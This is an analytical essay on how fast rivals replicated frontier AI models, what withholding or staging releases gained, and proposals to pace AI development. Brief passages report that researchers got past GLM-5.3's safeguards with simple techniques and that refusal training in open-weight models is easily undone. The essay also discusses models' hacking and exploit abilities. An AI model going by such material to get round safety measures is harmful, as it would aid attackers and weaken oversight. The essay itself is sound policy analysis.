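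| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 16 days on hacking puzzles, 4 to 6 months fully (OpenAI) | 5 months for a near match (GLM-5.3), 7 for a possible match (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Weights, design, and the model itself from most customers | OpenAI's parallel work, training aimed at hacking, possibly distillation |

The six cases can't show how much any one factor shortened the lag, because nearly everything differed between them. It is better to compare groups that replicated the same model, because its developer withheld the same details from all of them from the same day.

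| Followers | Main difference between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: the Brown students and Connor Leahy | The students had training code that already worked | The students matched GPT-2, and Leahy fell far short |
| GPT-3: DeepMind and Google | DeepMind was already scaling up language models | 7 months against about 18 |
| GPT-3: Meta and EleutherAI | Meta had far more chips | 175 billion parameters against 20 billion |
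| ChatGPT: Anthropic and Stanford | Anthropic had a strong base model | Anthropic matched ChatGPT, and Stanford matched mainly its style |
| GPT-4: Mistral in February and in July 2024 | Mistral used twice as much compute in July | The first model fell short, and the second matched |
| o1-preview: DeepSeek and Meta | DeepSeek had already done research on reasoning | 4 months, by which time Meta had released nothing comparable |

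These comparisons aren't clean either, because the followers also differed in experience and methods. But they support a rough ranking, starting with the factor that best explains why some lags were shorter than others:

1. Computing power limited how capable a model each follower could train, and its falling cost let poorer developers in later.
2. A follower's earlier work explains why some companies with enough chips were much faster than others.
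3. Public methods, code and datasets were decisive for students and volunteers, but saved large companies only weeks or a few months.
4. Distillation may have saved several months since 2025, but outsiders can't tell which matches depended on it.
5. Proof that something works persuaded laboratories to try it. They all got the news at once, so it can't explain why some were faster.
6. Leaked weights had one large effect, with Llama, which was already behind the frontier.
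7. Staff moves probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.
8. Espionage has no known part in any of the six matches.

The first two places are fairly secure. Distillation would belong higher if the American accusations against Chinese developers are right.

### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose a leader trains a model with C operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for that level of ability g-fold each year. After t years, a follower needs only C/gᵗ. If the follower has k times less compute than the leader, it can match the model once gᵗ = k, so

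lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates g at about 6. With a tenfold compute gap, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If distillation shrinks the effective gap to 3.3-fold, the lag falls to about 8 months. Counting distillation separately is reasonable because the estimate of g excludes distilled models.

To get that estimate, the researchers first compared models within three generations of Llama. Meta trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes, so the differences in score show how much ability extra compute buys. On the researchers' scale, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of leading models and found that better methods had added 0.297 a year:

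g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The three generations gave very different answers, from 4 to 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. When the researchers instead followed the models with the most efficient methods, they got 9. The choice of g changes the lag a great deal:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a 3.3-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B suggest | 25 months | 13 months |
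| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

If g were 1, a follower could never catch up without getting more compute.

The formula fits some cases much better than others. Qwen2-72B used a seventh of GPT-4's compute, which implies a lag of 13 months if g is 6. The fairer test is to count from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and Alibaba released Qwen2-72B 22 months after that. Counting from GPT-4's announcement, the lag was 15 months.

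The tenfold gap between o1 and R1, which is partly a guess, implies a lag of 15 months, but DeepSeek needed four. Reasoning was cheap to add. The expensive part for DeepSeek was catching up with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months before o1-preview.

The formula fails for Google and GPT-3. Google had at least as much compute as OpenAI, so k was at most 1 and the formula predicts no lag. Google took 18 months because it had other priorities. The formula therefore applies only to a follower that is already trying to replicate the model but lacks the compute.

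### What the formula leaves out

A follower's compute usually grows while it waits. If it grows h-fold a year, the lag becomes

lag in years = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln h)

A follower that triples its compute each year takes about 10 months to close a tenfold gap and 5 months to close a 3.3-fold gap. The 5-month figure is close to the four to six months that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement could be luck.

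A successful company can realistically triple its spending on computing each year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending was tripling annually and Anthropic's was quadrupling. The leader's growth makes k larger for its next model, but doesn't protect one it has already announced.

The formula also counts only the final training run, but a follower must first work out how to train the model. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the research.

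Even a follower that knew exactly what to do would need time to train the model, perhaps three months for a new base model. This training time is better treated as a minimum for the lag than added to it, because the estimate of g already uses release dates. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have begun work on it before Anthropic's announcement.

A small follower may not benefit from the full sixfold improvement either, because some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

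*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that developers whose training runs grew with the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' efficiency gains were about as large as their gains from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better method doesn't help a developer at all until the developer has enough compute to use it. A tenfold gap would then take more than 15 months to close.

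### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two results of cheaper training. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can do it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, for the leader as well as everyone else (the performance effect).

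They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches a new capability first. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of them has.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Both chips and methods contributed to the fall. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Combining that with a sixfold yearly gain from methods gives a gain of about 8.5-fold a year, which cuts the lag for a tenfold gap in spending from 15 months to 13.

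Together, the two effects explain why anyone can now train a GPT-2 for less than $100 while followers remain months behind the newest models. If k and g stay the same, followers eventually match every model, each after the same delay.

Followers can catch up on a task where the leader has little room to improve. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a developer a meaningful lead on that task.

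Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone gets each improvement at once, then considered what happens when they don't. Leading developers had largely stopped publishing their best methods by 2023, and some were designing their own chips. If the leader gets improvements first, its training costs fall sooner than its followers' costs, and the lag grows.

### Frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

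In a rare disclosure on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

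That is less than five times what GPT-4 took, and less than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 32,000 of them would finish such a run in three months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would cost between 1% and 2% of that.

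Several followers could afford that. They would still need Anthropic's methods or equally good ones, and finding those takes many experiments. For this reason, Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. For 2026 models, k in the formula should therefore compare whole research budgets instead of single training runs.

Anthropic treats its methods as valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found informative because Anthropic removed it, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

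backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Kaplan's word "most" allows exceptions, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed that Fable 5 took three times that much, and that methods discovered since then would let someone match it with 10²⁶.

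Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged he couldn't see their data.

### Earlier work, and the news that something is possible

Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic replicated a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, a company with a strong base model and the right staff needed little more than OpenAI's hints. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, so release dates can greatly overstate how long a rival took to replicate a model.

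News of a success can also help people outside the large companies. A small academic team built a near-copy of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. By Ho's rough estimate, it used about half as much compute.

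In both cases the news came with technical hints, so neither shows how much it helps others to know only that something worked. News probably mattered most for GPT-3, which Cottier roughly guesses sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. By 2026 every leading laboratory already believed that a better model was possible.

### Public code, leaks, staff and spies

Each follower that publishes its work makes replication easier for the next, as Grover did for the Brown students. Secrecy therefore protects a leader's method only until a follower publishes one that works as well, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models. This may be why hiding GPT-4's design seems to have delayed rivals so little.

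The Llama leak spared people the cost of a training run, but it did not help anyone match the best models of the time because Llama was already behind the frontier. A leak of the newest model would reduce the lag to zero, regardless of k and g.

Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies or governments could steal weights. None of the matches looks like the result of theft. A stolen copy would have the original's strengths and weaknesses, whereas R1 was worse than o1 at recalling facts and GLM-5.3 was worse than Mythos Preview at long attacks. Theft of training methods would be much harder to notice, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

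Employees can legally take the same knowledge to a new employer. Pilz and colleagues thought that once laboratories stopped publishing, efficiency gains spread mainly through people changing jobs. The founders of Anthropic and Mistral had all worked at leading laboratories, but both companies also raised enough money to buy a lot of compute, so we can't tell from their success how much the experience helped.

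### Copying in both directions

Ho argues that a shortcut lets a follower overtake the leader only if it helps the follower more. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Leading laboratories and DeepSeek read each other's papers, and an open-weight model is even easier to study. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also leave universities for the richest laboratories. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

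A shortage of compute pushes companies to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But the Transformer architecture, the evidence that larger models improve predictably, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Ho therefore doubts that poorer laboratories will innovate faster than richer ones. He considers distillation the main exception to his argument, because a weak model can learn much more from a strong one than the other way round.

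Ho's argument is about the race for the lead and applies less to the replication lag. An equivalent of Mythos Preview arrives sooner if Z.AI copies a good idea, even if Anthropic has copied one from Z.AI in the meantime. The leader's copying affects only how far ahead its next model is.

### What could widen the gap

In April 2026 Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips and its own chip industry is behind. Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, said the gap might actually be widening. An overseas data centre may supply about 750 H100s to a Chinese company without an American licence. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

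Chinese developers have other sources of computing power, including domestic chips, smuggled chips and whatever the licences allow. Much of the world's AI computing power is also outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Their share may be growing.

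The lag should grow much more slowly than the compute gap. With g at 6, each doubling of k adds less than five months to the lag, and k would have to rise from 10 to 100 to double it. This may partly explain why open-weight models didn't fall further behind in late 2025 and early 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) called that surprising given the difference in compute. The article also argues that benchmarks miss some of what makes closed models useful, so the real gap may have grown more than the measured one.

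It predicts that Chinese developers could have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, followed by weaker models three to nine months later. It also expects closed laboratories to benefit because people's work with their coding agents provides training material that a developer with fewer users can't easily get.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May. Writing code faster doesn't speed up research as much, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

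Followers can also use AI in their research, including the leaders' public models, so a leader's exclusive advantage comes from models it hasn't released. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That difference is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's researchers could use the internal model, but rivals could not use it or train on its outputs.

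## How much time a staged or withheld release gains

The time gained by staging or withholding a release is the difference between when people got a capability and when they would have got it if the developer had acted differently. OpenAI took 264 days to release all of GPT-2, but that is not the time it gained. Holding a model back can gain months compared with publishing its weights at once, but only days compared with selling access through a service with good filters.

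### Compared with publishing the weights at once

Suppose a developer would otherwise have published the weights on the day it announced the model. If it holds them back, outsiders must wait until it releases them or until someone else publishes a model as good, whichever comes first:

time gained = the shorter of the staging period and the lag to the first open-weight match

OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 after 264 days, but the Brown students published their copy after 189, so OpenAI gained at most 189 days. For the remaining 75 days, anyone who knew about the copy could use it instead. The delay was shorter for some groups, because more than five had private copies by August, and OpenAI's policy delayed each group only until that group's copy worked.

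A developer's release plans can also affect how long replication takes. Withholding a model creates some of the demand for copies, because nobody needs to copy a model that anyone can download. OpenAI gave no release schedule for the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. If it had promised to release the model in November, outsiders might have had less reason to spend $50,000 worth of computing on a copy in August.

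When a developer never publishes the weights, the time gained is the lag. This was 15 to 16 months for GPT-4, 130 days for o1-preview and, if GLM-5.3 was close enough to count as a match, 143 days for Claude Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives figures that support counting the model as a match, at least for building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

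### Compared with a guarded public service

Anthropic was never going to publish the weights of Mythos Preview, so its realistic alternative in April 2026 was to sell access to everyone, with filters against hacking requests. It launched Fable 5 that way 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

Compared with launching a guarded service on 7 April, Anthropic's restrictions could prevent attackers from misusing the model through Anthropic's own service and rivals from training on its outputs. Neither benefit could last more than 63 days. For solving hacking puzzles, the protection against misuse lasted at most 16 days, because OpenAI then put GPT-5.5 on general sale. For building exploits, where GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker, it could have lasted the full 63 days.

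The second benefit probably amounted to less than 63 days. Nathan Lambert estimates that distillation saves a few months of progress in a specific domain, so losing access to one teacher model for two months should set a follower back by only part of that. Followers could also keep querying Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products.

Both benefits depend on how well filters would have worked in April. Perfect filters would have kept attackers from getting help and rivals from getting examples of hacking, so withholding the model would have gained almost nothing against either. If the filters had often failed, the 63 days would have helped much more. Anthropic planned to test its safeguards on a weaker model first, which suggests it did not yet trust them with this one.

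One drawback of the restrictions was that defenders outside Project Glasswing also went without the model for those 63 days. Some people may have waited longer. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes an export restriction that had effectively banned Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Nobody can put a single number on what withholding Mythos Preview gained. Outsiders can't tell how many attacks a public release would have made possible, or how many of those Anthropic's filters would have stopped. They also don't know whether Z.ai or Moonshot would have trained on the model's outputs, or how much that would have helped them.

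### Weights, access, methods and the announcement

A developer can withhold several things separately, and each one slows different people.

| Withheld | Who is slowed | Evidence of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who can't afford to train an equivalent | 23 months or more for GPT-3, about 4 for o1-preview |
| Access to the service | Attackers without a substitute, and rivals who distil | At most 63 days for Mythos Preview |
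| Methods, code and data | Mainly small groups | For GPT-3, a few weeks for Meta and about three months for EleutherAI |
| The announcement | Rivals who need convincing that the approach works | OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, with an unknown effect on rivals |

Weights matter most because they let people skip development, the expensive stage. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that the computing for the largest practical use of a model like GPT-3 would cost about 20% as much as the computing to develop it, with a range of 10% to 68%. He concluded that people who want to limit a model's spread should focus on the development stage, because few groups can afford it.

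Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software tools. A laboratory that withholds a model but publicizes its abilities may therefore still give rivals the information that helps them most.

Announcing Mythos Preview may have sped up its replication. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and published it about six to nine months before the earlier trend implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. If the announcement caused a third of that lead, it brought the open-weight equivalent forward by two to three months, about as long as Anthropic delayed public release. But it may have had no effect, since Z.ai may have already planned the training.

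A laboratory that says nothing about a model gives most defenders no reason to prepare, and it can't rely on the model staying secret if it briefs dozens of organisations. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with many partners before announcing it, and a draft of the announcement leaked.

Laboratories also withhold their work less often than they could because they fear that a rival will publish first. Cottier thought they should examine that fear more closely. He estimated that a rival would have needed at least another month to make the same discoveries, and even one month would have given OpenAI some time to wait.

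### The case for adaptation buffers

Delaying a release is more useful if people act during the delay, as OpenAI argued in an August 2019 report on GPT-2 led by its researcher Irene Solaiman. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in the report that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate misuse. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called the release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details such decisions involve.

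Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing AI research can help attackers or defenders more, depending on whether an effective defence exists and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the software's maker can fix it. If no fix exists, early publication gives defenders little to act on. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that publishing their work helps defenders as often as publishing software flaws does.

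Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, turns this line of thought into a general strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts from the observation that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it would find it much harder to keep a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands indefinitely.

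She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests that developers can lengthen this period by delaying wide availability, as they already do when they keep the strongest models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

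Much of the preparation Toner has in mind doesn't involve AI. For cyberattacks, it includes training the operators of power and water systems and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

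*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper favours adaptation as a complement to limiting who has advanced AI, because limits become less feasible as more companies can build it and because they block good uses as well as bad ones.

### Whether defenders can rely on the buffer

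Staging or withholding a release works best if people can predict how much time it will gain, but so far they can do so only roughly. Trends measured by Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months, but GLM-5.3 came close in less than five. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, was closer with his guess of six months. Defenders who planned around the trends would have had less than half the time they expected, so it is safer to plan around the shortest recent lag.

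The ability itself is no easier to forecast. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so for most defenders the buffer began only when Anthropic announced the model. A buffer could also end without a new model if, as Toner mentions, someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then get no warning.

Defenders also need the strong model, or at least the results of using it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for "cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems". In April, about 50 organisations had that access. They maintain software that billions of people use, so their fixes protect many others. But a hospital or a small software project had to wait for somebody else to make the fixes.

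Open-weight models can fill part of this need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates models, called this overstated, noting that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

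Papadatos's point is the most serious problem for the strategy because it concerns whether defenders can act within months. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could, but most open-source maintainers apparently could not, judging by how few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them were marked as fixed by November. Even professional responders to cyberattacks were under strain by late October, according to press reports that Lambert cites.

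A five-month buffer is therefore useful to large organisations that already have security teams. Its value to everyone else depends on how quickly those organisations' fixes reach them. Some of Toner's other measures, such as developing new vaccines or retraining a whole industry, would take much longer, so governments would have to start them before a dangerous model exists.

### Objections to holding models back

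One objection is that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's report on the dispute over GLM-5.3 (2026). The objection applies even though every delay ends, because the leading laboratories keep producing new models. If each one takes six months to reach the public, the public is always six months behind. Defenders of staging can better answer the objection by pointing to competition between closed laboratories, since OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within 16 days. Competition prevents one company from holding all the power, but it doesn't give access to people whom every laboratory turns away.

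Governments could take release decisions away from companies, but that has risks too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even then, the controls could work because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. This is a strong argument against trying to contain an ability permanently, and Toner agrees with much of it. It is weaker against a company delaying a release by a few months, which needs no inspectors.

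Restrictions also exclude researchers. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires a model's weights. Developers can help by giving researchers early access or publishing samples of a model's output, as OpenAI did. But a company that chooses which researchers get access may avoid its harshest critics, and most outsiders will still have to wait.

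Critics have suspected a marketing motive since 2019, when some researchers dismissed the withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Both sides of the current argument have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models. Independent tests can settle whether a model is dangerous regardless of anyone's motives, and they confirmed that Mythos Preview was ahead at building exploits. Even when a developer's motives are good, publicity may attract the rivals it wants to delay.

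Others doubt that the danger justifies any delay. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and a developer has no record of how people use its model on private machines.

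Preparation can't remove every harm. For example, nobody can update people's immune systems the way software makers can fix a flaw within weeks. Toner believed the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. She also warned that the strategy might fail if several dangers arrived at once, and she didn't extend it to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, since society had no experience of adapting to that.

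A delay still has some value when nobody can prepare. Keeping a model from attackers for five months prevents the damage they would have done with it in that time, but it also deprives other people of five months of the model's benefits. Holding a model back without preparing therefore makes sense only if it would do more harm than good, and in that case the developer has little reason to release it later either, unless something else changes.

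### Two weeks from Z.ai, twelve days from Moonshot

Open-weight developers have begun to use short delays of their own.

| Model | Announced or first offered | Weights public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June | 3 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | Due by 27 July | 11 |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 |

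IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it delayed the weights to add two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cybersecurity ability. Vetted security partners took part, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No open-weight model as good at hacking seems to have appeared in the meantime, so the delay gained 14 days, or 11 if Z.ai normally waits three days.

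The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This might affect a few large cloud companies, but not a criminal who runs a private copy.

Moonshot's 12-day interval for K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of caution, because the company had also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing that model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the 11 days were for settling technical details with the companies and volunteers who would run the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) dates the K3.1 Pro announcement to 24 October, Beijing time, which would make both intervals 11 days.

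The real precaution with K3.1 Pro was in its training. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's own scores on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
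| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By these figures, Moonshot achieved its limited aim. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points above DeepSeek's model, and with them it scored about five points below. But the cuts prevent only about one in ten of an attacker's successes. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points on K3 in the 99 days between their announcements. At that pace, the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up equal about 16 days of progress. This estimate is loose because points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain.

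Constantin says this is Moonshot's in-house test, so its scores can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench. This weakens the case that K3.1 Pro has overtaken Mythos Preview.

Removing training data may still be a better precaution for an open-weight model than a short delay, because it keeps working after release. According to AISI, people with the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse requests. Restoring missing knowledge is possible but takes more skill, because they would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

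### What a fortnight can achieve

Two weeks is enough for a developer to test its own model and give a few partners early access. A serious software bug also takes about two weeks to fix, on average, after someone reports it. A large company with early access, such as Palo Alto Networks, could therefore find and fix some of the worst flaws in its products in that time, though its customers would still have to install the updates.

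Independent evaluators have needed about three weeks to assess a newly released model. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic note that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, 20 days after that model's weights. If evaluators get no access before the announcement and work at the same speed, a two-week delay would end before outside evaluators could judge whether the release is wise.

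The two weeks of extra evaluation did not make GLM-5.3's safeguards strong, since Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple techniques. Z.ai may have learned a lot about the danger in that time, but it released the model anyway. A fixed delay can prevent a bad release only if the developer is willing to extend it when the tests go badly.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Its sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend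 the wait.

This rule would restrict what a laboratory does with its own model, but the waiting period itself would not stop the laboratory from selling the model. The rule would give defenders time by delaying the next dangerous ability, while withholding a release delays public access to an ability that already exists.

Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. On 3 December the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was 93 days behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. A 90-day wait would use up nearly all of that lead if the laboratory made no progress in the meantime. Estimates from 2026 put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, so the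 same wait would leave one to four months.

Laboratories would not stand still, however, because they could keep doing research with their previous models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published that group's own estimates:

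| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The total delay can exceed one wait because the rule would apply again to each new model. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, so their estimates are not independent, and Lifland describes his figures as the middle of very wide ranges. The estimates also assume that AI does more and more of the research, which nobody has yet observed. Still, they give a reason to doubt that this rule alone would gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

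The 14-day wait is Anthropic's voluntary version, which it calls an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short. He assumes that once self-improvement takes off, AI will reach a critical level of ability after six more generations of Claude. If each wait delays progress by its full length, the total delay is 84 days.

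Anthropic also revealed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at six weeks or more, with pretraining of the next model moving from November to January. In Lifland's model, the delay counts as only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

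Slower progress at the frontier may or may not help defenders, depending on whether followers slow down too. Suppose an American laboratory would reach a dangerous ability in January and a Chinese developer would publish an equivalent in July, leaving a six-month buffer. If a waiting period delays the American laboratory by four months but not the Chinese developer, the ability first appears in May and the buffer shrinks to two months. If the Chinese developer is also delayed by four months, the buffer stays at six months and everyone has four more months before it begins.

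Followers would probably slow down somewhat, since they learn from the leaders' models and methods, but nobody knows by how much. American legislation could not make a Chinese developer wait. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
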